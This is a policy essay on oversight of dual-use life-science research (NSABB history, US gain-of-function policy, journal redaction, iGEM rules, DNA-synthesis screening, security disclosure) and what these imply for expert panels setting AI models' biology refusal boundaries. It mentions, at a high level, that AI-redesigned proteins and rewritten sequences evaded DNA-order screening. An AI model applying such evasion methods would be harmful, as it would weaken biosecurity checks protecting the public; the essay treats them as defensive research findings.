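In 2014, government laboratories reported a series of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu samples. None involved enhanced viruses, but the accidents reopened the argument about gain-of-function research. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that scientists could do it safely. In October the White House paused federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

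The board met only once between March 2012 and October 2014, although its charter required two meetings a year, according to Reuters (2014). Osterholm told Reuters that NIH had scheduled three telephone meetings about weighing the risks and benefits of gain-of-function work and cancelled each at the last minute. NIH said it had not needed the board.

In July 2014, NIH told 11 of the 23 voting members that it was replacing them. CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* quotes NIH's explanation that this was routine rotation and that it had already extended these members' terms several times. Relman had "some suspicion" that members' opinions had played a part, but no evidence. Keim rejected the idea. The list of retiring members in the board's October minutes (NSABB, 2014) favours Keim's view. It includes Relman and Osterholm, who had voted against publishing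 Fouchier's paper, but also Michael Imperiale, who had favoured publishing both papers. The board's long silence is better evidence of its sponsor's power. NIH could stop the board from giving advice without dismissing anyone, because the members could not call a meeting themselves.

When the government did ask for advice, it followed much of it. The main exchanges up to 2024 were as follows.

| Board's advice | Government's response |
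|---|---|
| 2007: screen projects for DURC from the start | 2012: first DURC policy, nearly five years later |
| 2016: give extra review to any work likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen | 2017: adopted the definition, but exempted surveillance and vaccine work |
| 2023: include moderately transmissible or virulent pathogens, end the exemptions, and merge the separate policies | 2024: a single policy that ended the exemptions and broadened the definition, but dropped an important safeguard |

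The safeguard was a rule that researchers should not create a dangerous pathogen unless it could plausibly cause a pandemic anyway. Epstein calls it the most important of the review principles, because studying a pathogen that would otherwise never exist adds a risk and offers little protection. The board included a version of the rule in 2016 and suggested only minor changes to the principles in 2023. The 2024 policy adopted most of the board's text but dropped this rule, which Epstein finds hard to explain.

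### Applying the definitions consistently

The board's record is an imperfect test of whether a mixed panel can classify borderline work consistently. In 2005 it quickly advised full publication of papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed millions of people. Keim later said that those papers raised many of the same issues as the bird flu papers and that he wished the board had taken longer over them. The board advised redacting the bird flu papers in 2011 and publishing them in 2012, when a third of the members opposed publishing one paper. But the papers and the members' options differed across these reviews. Measuring consistency would require giving several panels the same manuscripts and the same choices, which nobody did.

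Later evidence suggests that experts outside the board found its definitions hard to apply. In December 2017, the health department adopted a framework based on the board's 2016 advice, and officials reviewed only four research proposals under it in about seven years. But in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category the framework covered. Several of them may have worked at the same institution. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the relevant work, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

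People have disagreed even about what "gain-of-function" means. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein explains that Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that the federal framework required officials to review.

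### The executive order and the policy of 2026

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

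The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), almost eleven months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Six of the seven experiments of concern from 2004 remain on that list in some form, all except weaponisation. The list also includes bringing back an extinct pathogen and making a population more susceptible to infection.

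Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding, but only after a new independent body reviews it. Funding agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up this body. It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly on its recommendations every year. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their projects are not dangerous. The executive order's suspension of funding remains in force until agencies have in place both the body and their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

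This arrangement deals with the problem of late advice, because reviewers see a project before anyone funds it. Their independence is less certain, since the agencies that fund the research also create the body that reviews it. Reviewers will also have to decide whether a project poses a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome or only a possibility of one, which determines whether it is banned or just reviewed. The board members who split twelve to six over Fouchier's work in March 2012 might well have disagreed about which category his project belonged in.

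The new policy does not mention the NSABB, and the board's current status is unclear. US law still requires the board, and the health department named a new chair, Rachel Levinson, in January 2025 (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025). But NIH's official page for the board lists only five voting members, and it shows no meeting after November 2024 and no report on research oversight after March 2023. The latest charter there is dated 7 April 2024 and had a term of two years unless the government renewed it.

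The board has unfinished work on AI. A working group was asked to recommend ways to test whether AI models could help with dangerous biology, and ways to prevent misuse with little disruption to legitimate users. Its instructions gave examples such as safeguards on access to deployed models and checks on customers' identities, which are similar to the classifiers and trusted access schemes that AI companies now run. The page lists no report from the group. The 2026 policy does not fill the gap, because it does not apply to purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. A separate group of officials will monitor the combination of AI and biology.

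### A similar panel for an AI company

An AI company can let its advisers recommend restricted access, which is similar to an option the board wanted but could not have. In 2012 even the members who voted to publish saw a critical need for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had good reason to see them. A panel advising an AI company could recommend that a model answer a category of virology questions only for verified researchers, and a company with a trusted access scheme to vet them could do this without negotiating with foreign governments.

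The panel would still depend on the company to tell it what was possible. The board's members could not check in two days whether selective sharing was really unworkable, and advisers would have similar trouble checking a claim that a more precise classifier would take months to build. They would have more options if the company consulted them while it was still designing the safeguards. A panel that joined just before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 could have done little except choose between a very broad block on biology and a delay. Unlike a journal, though, a company can revise its decision. Osterholm said of publication that "you can't unring a bell", and a model's past answers can't be taken back either, but the company can tighten or loosen the rule for future ones.

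A panel could not review requests one at a time, because a classifier sorts millions of them and the board needed more than five weeks for two manuscripts. Advisers would have to write general rules for the classifier to apply. The 2017 framework led to only four reviews, which suggests that writing rules may not be enough. Advisers would also need to see regular samples of what the classifier had blocked and allowed, to check whether the panel's definition was catching the intended cases.

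The company would also control the panel at least as firmly as NIH controlled the board. NIH was bound by a public charter and federal rules on notice, records and closed meetings. After Osterholm's letter leaked, a Senate committee took up the dispute. A company's advisers have none of these protections unless they negotiate them. Political control has its own dangers, however. FASEB, a federation of US biological societies, has protested against the dismissal of the entire National Science Board, which advises the president and Congress.

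To address the failures of 2012, Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget. It could call its own meetings, set its own agenda and limit the role of funders in discussing work they had paid for. A contract between a company and a scientific society could include much of this. The society could choose a panel's members for fixed terms, and any few of them could call a meeting. The panel could also publish its votes and the reasons on each side without the dangerous details, as the board did in March 2012.

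## Publication review by journal editors

Journal editors are gatekeepers who decide case by case whether to publish information. The NSABB could only advise on the two bird flu papers of 2011, but the editors of *Science* and *Nature* could publish or reject them. Most journal editors trained as scientists, so their record is a fair guide to how specialists behave when they have the final say over particular pieces of dual-use information.

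### The statement of 2003

After the anthrax letters of 2001, some authors asked the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which then published 11 journals, to let them leave critical details out of their papers in case someone misused them. Atlas (2003), who was ASM's president at the time, explains in *Preserving Scientific Integrity and Safeguarding Our Citizens* that this worried the society because other scientists cannot repeat an experiment, and reviewers cannot properly check it, if the paper omits the method. ASM asked the US National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers and security experts together, and they met on 9 January 2003.

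A smaller group met the next day, and its discussion led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, and officials from NIH, the Department of Energy and the White House science office. They promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and to set up ways to review papers that raised security concerns. If an editor concluded that the potential harm of publication outweighed the potential benefit, the paper "should be modified, or not be published".

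Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, but admitted they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". Editors therefore had no agreed way to measure either side of the test they had to apply.

Atlas wanted scientists to set the rules before people who knew less about the value of open research did it for them. Atlas named the Asilomar conference as the closest precedent, and lawyers had given the scientists there much the same advice. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed government rules.

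### How a paper is reviewed

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the best-documented review procedures. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini et al., 2023) describes how ASM's 16 journals automatically search each manuscript for worrying phrases and for the names of pathogens and toxins on a federal list. Reviewers also answer questions about possible misuse. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief, who may consult a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

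*The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) compares this procedure with those of seven other organisations, including *Science*. ASM's committee decides by majority vote, while the reviewing team at *Science* looks for consensus and may consult outside experts. The *Science* team also sees its role as more neutral, and focuses on whether authors have accurately reported the precautions already taken. According to *Science Editor*, both *Science* and *PNAS* ask authors to flag their own work if it is potentially dual-use.

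An editor can publish the paper in full, publish it with an editorial explaining the decision, ask for changes, leave out sensitive details or reject it. Some publishers also claim the right to act after publication. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, for example, allows it to correct, retract or remove a published paper.

None of the eight organisations that Greene and colleagues studied routinely weighed the benefits of research against its risks, although the 2003 statement had made this the test for publication. All of them judged risk qualitatively, usually in informal discussions that they found hard to describe afterwards. The resulting decisions may be sensible, but a newcomer would struggle to reproduce them.

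### What the low refusal rate means

Editors almost never refuse a paper on security grounds. Gordon and colleagues report that ASM's journals had never rejected or redacted one for that reason. Nightingale (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, cites a study of 127 chief editors, none of whom had refused a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone. Nightingale also mentions an exception from a 2008 international meeting, where the editor of another journal said it had rejected two dual-use manuscripts. It rejected one of them after the author would not make satisfactory changes, and that manuscript later appeared elsewhere.

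Many editors may never have had to decide whether to publish a dual-use paper. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7 per cent of the 155 had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 per cent, or about nine journals, had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

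A count of zero refusals proves little with so few cases. If those nine journals had each reviewed one dual-use paper and refused none, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 28 per cent. The counts also exclude papers that authors toned down before submitting, and papers that editors rejected for both security and scientific reasons.

A low rate could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that editors fail to notice them, or that editors notice them and publish anyway. The last explanation has some support. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that a 1985 US directive leaves fundamental research either open or classified, and that editors have almost always published worrying papers in full. An editor who wanted to limit a paper's circulation had no ready way to do so.

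Automated screening has not settled how common such papers are. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post work before peer review. A keyword filter kept 2,361 of them, and the language model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent for signs of risk and flagged 232. If it flagged the rest of the filtered papers at the same rate, it would flag about one bioRxiv paper in a hundred, a far larger share than editors refuse.

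But the flags depend heavily on which model does the scoring. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score about a sixth as high. GPT-4.1's scores also varied when it repeated the task, and they were not consistent enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for firm conclusions. Sharma and colleagues had no large set of human judgments to check the models against, and they say that a flag does not mean a paper would help anyone do harm.

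The counts therefore can't show that editors refuse the right papers, only that they rarely use their power to refuse. That should ease the fear that a panel of scientists would block everything that sounds dangerous, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried that a panel would refuse too little.

Nightingale reports that editors at the 2008 meeting did not want to be the only gatekeepers and asked for review from the funding stage onwards. Editors see a manuscript only after the experiment is over, and one journal's caution cannot keep a paper from readers if another outlet will publish it. A representative of *Science* told Greene and colleagues that authors might choose less restrictive outlets, including some preprint servers.

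### A toxin sequence withheld

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. They had found that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it, and they worried about publishing its genetic sequence. The journal normally required authors to put sequences in a public database, but it waived the rule at the scientists' request and printed the papers without the sequence.

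Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) praised the decision to publish a redacted paper in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, and knew of no earlier life sciences paper redacted for security reasons. The six included NSABB members who had voted on opposite sides over Fouchier's bird flu paper, so people who disagreed about full publication could still agree on partial publication. The researchers behind the redacted paper and the journal that published it had consulted members of the US government but not the NSABB.

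The redaction was supposed to last only until someone developed an antitoxin. Casadevall and colleagues noted that no one had settled who counted as a responsible scientist, who could see the sequence, who would preserve it, or when the secrecy would end.

It ended in December 2014, when Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues published a draft genome of the strain (*Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*). Most of them worked at the US Food and Drug Administration. The Californian team published a complete version in 2021 (Dover, Barash and colleagues, *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*).

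Later findings also undermined the original reason for secrecy. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, other laboratories that received the strain contradicted the first findings on both how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues argue that restricting the data had limited how many groups could work on a treatment, and that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

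The journal acted reasonably on what it knew in 2013. But it withheld the sequence mainly because of a result that few outsiders could check without it. An AI company could make the same mistake if its model refused questions about a supposed danger and so slowed the researchers best able to show that the danger was exaggerated.

### Graded release

Graded release gives different readers different amounts of detail. A recent example is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), which *Science* published on 2 October 2025. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for sequences that resemble known hazards. Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and thousands of the variants passed the screening. They then worked with four companies on software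 patches that, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, detected the variants much better.

The paper would help companies fix their screening, but it could also show attackers how to get past companies that hadn't fixed theirs. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the White House National Security Council, saw an early version at a workshop in October 2023 and told the team they probably shouldn't distribute it. Two years later, *Science* printed the main findings, while the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation. Researchers who want them must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. The material is divided into tiers by risk, and approved users sign an agreement before they receive any of it.

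This is close to the controlled access that NSABB members wanted in 2012. It also settles some questions left open in 2013, because a named body now holds the data and decides who may see them. But in the National Academies' workshop account, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that academic researchers and small start-ups cannot afford to build such systems and will need government funding.

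### The most cautious reviewer

James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, one of Wittmann's co-authors, described the pre-publication review at the same workshop. Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their personal tolerance for risk. Because the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied, the most cautious could have an outsized influence. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons. Diggans concluded that "we need more formal norms around how we draw lines".

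The effect grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each reviewer objects to one passage in ten, independently of the other reviewers.

| Number of reviewers | Passages removed if one objection is enough | Passages removed if a majority must object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

Real reviewers would often object to the same passages, so the actual gap would be smaller. Even so, a company that added specialists to a panel to make it more representative could make its refusal boundary much stricter without anyone changing their mind. If the model refused only when the panel was unanimous, the most permissive member would have the outsized influence. The voting rule needs as much thought as the membership, and a company could steer the result by choosing either.

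How easily reviewers agree may also depend on what they are asked. At EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, outside experts reviewed a model before its release and agreed fairly easily. The company's Nick Sofroniew suggested that this was because it had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. A narrower question probably produces more agreement, but it may do so by excluding the unusual dangers that a cautious reviewer is there to notice.

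### From manuscripts to model requests

An editor has weeks to read a finished paper by named authors, who can explain their purpose and offer changes. An AI model may handle millions of requests, often from unidentified users, and its classifier has to assess each in seconds. A request may cover only one step of a longer project, but it often arrives before the experiment has begun, when a refusal could still affect what happens in the laboratory.

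If a classifier flagged 10,000 requests a day and each took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers. Specialists could therefore give second opinions only on a sample of decisions and on disputed categories.

The classifier would handle the rest using written criteria, which journals have mostly managed without. An experienced editor can recognise a worrying paper without being able to define one, but a company can't train a classifier on unstated intuition. Greene and colleagues found that organisations rarely document their practices formally and can lose what they have learned when staff leave. A panel advising an AI company would have to explain its reasoning much more fully than editors usually do, with examples of requests to refuse and requests to allow.

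AI companies' trusted access programmes are already a form of graded release, but the companies vet applicants themselves. In the Wittmann case, an outside body, rather than the authors or the journal, decides who may see the restricted material. A similar body could vet researchers for several AI companies, which would spare small laboratories from applying to each one and prevent any company from being the sole judge of its own customers.

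Recording reasons would make mistakes easier to find. Between 2017 and 2019, a group of journals tried asking authors to describe any dual-use oversight in a blank text box, but Greene and colleagues thought it had too little structure to capture how anyone had assessed the risk. A more useful record for a category of refused requests would include the feared harm, the evidence for it, any dissent among the specialists and a date for reconsidering. If the record for the botulinum sequence had included the reason "no antitoxin works", the first laboratory to find one that did would have known which decision to challenge.

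## Rules a community writes for itself: iGEM and DNA synthesis companies

Members of a community accept its standing rules as a condition of taking part, so they know beforehand what they may do and what they could lose by breaking them. Journal editors, by contrast, judge papers one at a time, after the experiment is over and mostly without written criteria. iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, has run a detailed system of community rules for years. Companies that make DNA to order and scientists who design proteins have also written rules for themselves, but they have less power to enforce them.

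### How iGEM checks a project

iGEM, short for International Genetically Engineered Machine, began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students designed DNA to make cells blink. According to *Meeting report*, an account of the competition, teams usually plan a project in spring, carry it out in the laboratory over the summer and present it in autumn. Five teams took part in 2004 and 397 in 2023, as Bao, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*, records. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) counts more than 400 in 2025, including teams from high schools.

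The system starts with a White List of organisms, genetic parts and activities that iGEM has approved in advance. Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups, with the most dangerous in group 4. Under iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2018), teams could use group 1 microbes, such as baker's yeast, without asking, but needed permission for group 2. iGEM banned the use of whole organisms from groups 3 and 4, and of any part of a group 4 organism.

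Before acquiring the material, a team must ask for permission by sending a check-in, a short form describing what it wants to use and how. In *Safety/Check In* (2019), iGEM told teams to expect most replies within a few days. iGEM (2021) said that a team continuing work it had approved in an earlier year could copy over the old form and get a faster answer.

Experts review every project, including those within the White List. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* describes two commercial partners. One runs software that screens for hazardous genetic parts, and the other supplies certified professionals who read each team's safety forms for risks the students missed. Serious concerns go to a volunteer Safety and Security Committee of specialists and current and former regulators from around the world.

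iGEM's *Safety/Do not Release* (2021) bars teams from deliberately releasing an engineered organism outside the laboratory, even inside a containing device. Under iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019), the committee makes the final decisions on safety, and a team that breaks the rules can be disqualified immediately. iGEM may also report the team to its university or school. It also rewards safety, which counts towards medals and has its own prize.

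According to iGEM's *Safety and Security Roles* (2021), approval gives a team permission to take part but does not certify that the project is safe or legal. The safety forms are public under iGEM's *Safety/Final Safety Form* (2021), so outsiders can see what a team proposed and how it planned to manage the risks.

In *iGEM and Gene Drives*, Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), two of whom are on iGEM's safety staff, give the best account of how this system works in practice. They acknowledge that many teams do not know the rules or do not follow them, which is why iGEM looks for undeclared work in several places, including the websites where teams write up their projects. But they give no totals for check-ins, breaches or disqualifications, so readers cannot tell from their account how often the system fails.

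### The gene drive nobody flagged

One documented failure involved gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow and so can spread through a wild population. iGEM's committee discussed them in 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy. But within 11 months of a key experiment in yeast, students from the University of Minnesota had tried to build a gene drive for the 2016 competition.

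iGEM found out only when the team arrived to present its work. The students had completed the general safety form, and a certified reviewer had read it without raising a concern. The university's biosafety office did not know about the gene drive either. The team used yeast, with no pathogens, invasive species or anything else that iGEM then treated as especially risky. The students never got a working drive, and leading researchers did not think the project dangerous, but iGEM regards it as a near miss.

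The committee drafted a policy during that year's event and published it in February 2017, after gene drive researchers reviewed it. Teams may not work on gene drives unless the committee grants an exception. To get one, the students and their faculty adviser must discuss their plans with an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator. Teams that fail to declare a gene drive can be disqualified.

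iGEM's old rules had missed the only real gene drive project. Under the new rule, three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee decided that all six were mistaken. Some were inserting genes at random places in the genome, while others were changing cells that could not pass the change to offspring. iGEM then added explicit exclusions to the rule's definition, and by 2022 no other team had declared a gene drive project.

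*Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs* argued in 2014 that stronger safety rules would expand the range of acceptable projects. This is plausible for group 2 microbes, because a check-in allows work that a flat ban would prevent, but doubtful for gene drives, which disappeared from the competition. Millett and colleagues think the extra paperwork and early warnings may have discouraged teams, and nobody knows how many safe projects the students dropped. Millett and colleagues also warn that review by a handful of experts cannot scale, and that such a small group may get something wrong.

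AI could expose another gap in the White List, which classifies a part by the organism it came from. A protein that an AI model designed from scratch has no obvious place on the list, although iGEM's software may still recognise a hazardous one. iGEM's *A declaration for equitable biosecurity*, which participants took to the Munich Security Conference in 2025, calls for biosecurity to be a core component of emerging technologies. A team cannot tell from this aim which AI tools it may use or what it must declare.

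### When the list gives no clear answer

*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* describes a more ordinary difficulty, from a 2018 check-in. A European team wanted to use a group of *Salmonella* genes in a harmless engineered system. The students first named a strain on the list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls. Their formal request named a close relative that was not on the list, though the genes did the same job in both.

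iGEM's committee and the team's own institution reviewed the safety plan and approved it. The export question was harder. The supplier was in Canada, and even the Canadian government's biosecurity specialists could not say whether the rules covered genes so similar to those of a listed strain. The students solved their problem by buying from a supplier inside the European Union, which left the legal question open.

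Human reviewers could judge the project on its merits because they knew who was doing the work, where, and with what precautions, while the list showed only where a gene came from.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA wrote their rule after a Guardian reporter embarrassed them in 2006 by ordering a segment of smallpox DNA and having it delivered to a London apartment, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. In 2009 the five largest suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) put their combined market share at 80 per cent.

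Consortium members follow a shared screening protocol, which they updated in 2017. Software compares the complete sequence of every order with a database of regulated pathogens, and staff examine close matches by hand. Each company also checks that the customer belongs to a recognised institution or business. To join, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not require later tests. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022.

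Students from the University of Lethbridge in Canada have tested the screening more than once as iGEM projects. In 2013 two companies caught toxin genes the team had disguised. In 2017 another Lethbridge team sent five companies sequences rewritten for an altered genetic code, and none recognised them. The students shared the results with the consortium and worked with it on improvements. Screening software later missed AI-redesigned proteins too, so passing a test on joining is weak evidence of how well a company screens years later.

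A supplier outside the consortium can sell DNA without paying for screening. Members have a commercial reason to keep their own screening costs down, but also to want every competitor to bear the same costs. This may help explain why the industry supports making screening a legal requirement, which Hopkins (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. A US policy described in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) allowed researchers to spend federal funds on DNA only if it came from companies that screen. In August 2026 Hopkins was still recommending ways to establish enforceable requirements in the United States. By then, after seventeen years of voluntary screening, most of the market was covered, but some suppliers still did not screen.

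### The protein designers' commitments

Scientists who use AI to design proteins have even less power over one another. Their *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments* grew out of an October 2023 meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reports 154 signatories by mid-March 2024, and the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports more than 170 for the year, all leaders of research teams.

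Signatories promise to avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm, to report worrying practices and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. The last promise is the most concrete. The Decoder reports that the signatories see DNA manufacture as the main checkpoint, because a designed protein cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Each promise to buy only from companies that screen also supports the DNA companies' own rules, by giving them a commercial reason to screen.

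The commitments are voluntary, so a scientist who never signs can go on designing proteins and releasing software. They depend largely on researchers to report their colleagues, and they bind individuals rather than their employers. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) says that several of the company's senior staff signed as individuals. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which built the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories, although GeekWire notes that Google had published its own AI commitments.

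Two years on, the field had not settled which tools to restrict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no clear and consistently applied boundaries for risky capabilities. Among 57 leading biological AI tools, it reports, 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. This does not necessarily breach the signatories' commitments, which favour open access unless a tool poses unresolved risks. But commitments this general seem to leave the difficult decisions to each developer. In Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, some researchers want strict gatekeeping, while others worry about poorly funded laboratories that rely on open software.

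### A pre-approved list for an AI model

iGEM's three categories could carry over to an AI model's refusal boundary.

| iGEM's category | What the team does | Possible counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| On the White List | Starts work | Routine tasks the model helps anyone with |
| Off the list | Sends a check-in and waits for approval | Dual-use work the model helps with once reviewers have approved the project |
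| Banned | Redesigns the project | Help the model refuses to everyone |

AI companies already write exemptions into their classifier constitutions. Under iGEM's design, specialists would write the list of exemptions, and researchers could read it before starting a project. Anyone whose work fell outside the list could apply for an exemption and know roughly when to expect an answer. Publishing the list would also be fairly safe, because an attacker would learn much less from a list of harmless tasks than from a list of dangerous ones.

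The entries would have to describe tasks, since a list of organisms would repeat the *Salmonella* problem. Wintermute and colleagues label each task in their refusal test by biosafety level, type of agent and risk category, so that developers can adjust refusals to the setting. A panel of specialists could approve combinations of those labels. But their test also includes hazards hidden in ordinary-looking work, and a model that stopped checking listed tasks would miss them. iGEM avoids this mistake by reviewing White List projects too.

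Check-ins would make human review practical because reviewers would assess each project once instead of judging every request. If 10,000 projects a year needed approval and each took two hours to review, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time reviewers, even if each project sent the model thousands of requests. The classifier would still have to detect when a user strayed from the approved plan.

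The approval could also be useful outside the AI company. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposes that design software attach a signed record of how a user produced a design, which could help others infer the user's intent. A DNA synthesis company that received such a record with an order would have more information than the sequence alone.

### Who could enforce the list

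iGEM can enforce its rules because it knows every team and controls something the students want. A user who signs up to an AI service under a false name can lose one account and open another. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes the case for verifying the scientist, as trusted access schemes do. Once reviewers know who a user is, they can withdraw approval and inform the user's institution, much as iGEM does.

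Verification could favour large organisations less than current trusted access schemes do. iGEM accepts high school teams and asks for a responsible supervisor and a credible safety plan rather than a compliance department. A similar check-in could let a small laboratory qualify for one project without meeting every condition a company sets for a pharmaceutical firm. It would still exclude independent researchers who have no supervisor.

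Enforcing the list against an AI company would be harder. A virology society can expel a virologist, but it has no comparable penalty for Anthropic or OpenAI. It could withdraw its endorsement and its members' help, which would matter only if the company valued them. The companies could form a consortium, adopt a list written by specialists and submit to regular retesting, which the DNA companies' protocol lacked. They might then feel less pressure to loosen their boundaries to win customers.

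Research funders have more leverage. They could pay for AI services only from companies that honour the list, just as the US policy used federal money to favour DNA companies that screen. This would influence any developer that wants universities as customers, but not people who run an open model on their own computers. Once they have downloaded the model, they no longer need its developer, whereas an attacker who uses an unscreened DNA supplier has to go back for each new order.

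## Disclosure norms among computer security researchers

Computer security researchers also wrote their own main rule, known as coordinated disclosure, but no competition organiser or industry consortium enforces it. The rule covers what researchers should do when they know of a software flaw that attackers could use. It leads to publication far more often than most biologists would accept for a dangerous pathogen, and it helps explain why security researchers have repeatedly objected to official limits on their work.

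### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the software). The vendor confirms the flaw, reserves a number for it in a public catalogue (a CVE number) and writes a patch. It then releases the patch with a security notice, and the researcher may publish the details. Radical Notion's *What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD)?* gives the usual deadline as around 90 days. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher may publish the flaw anyway.

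The deadline is a compromise between two older positions. In the 1990s many researchers posted flaws on public mailing lists as soon as they found them, because vendors often ignored private reports. This put pressure on vendors but exposed users until a patch arrived. Many vendors would have preferred that flaws never be published, which would have left users unaware that they were at risk. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before it is published, while the researcher can still threaten to publish.

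The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has mediated between researchers and vendors since 1988 and still sees the old conflict between them. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) compares inexperienced vendors' reactions to the stages of grief, from denial and anger to acceptance. The guide reports that most makers of conventional software now get a reasonable time to fix a flaw before publication. But CERT/CC claims no authority to set a standard, and after nearly three decades it had found no single right answer to many disclosure disputes.

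### Why security favours openness

Software can be repaired, and once a patch exists, publishing the flaw tells users why they should install the patch and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Defenders also need much of what attackers know, since a security team often has to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to confirm that the flaw is real.

Both arguments are weaker in biology, where the nearest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine or drug, which may take years rather than 90 days, or never arrive. When a journal withheld a botulinum toxin sequence until someone developed an antitoxin, it in effect imposed an embargo with no deadline.

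The case for disclosing security vulnerabilities openly depends on users being able to fix them. CERT/CC warns that announcing a vulnerability without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. Some connected devices need new firmware or even physical replacement, so their owners may stay exposed long after the details are public.

Secrecy is also less useful when attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves. If they have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it each day, they have about a 9 per cent chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1 per cent, the chance over 90 days rises to about 60 per cent, which removes most of the benefit of waiting.

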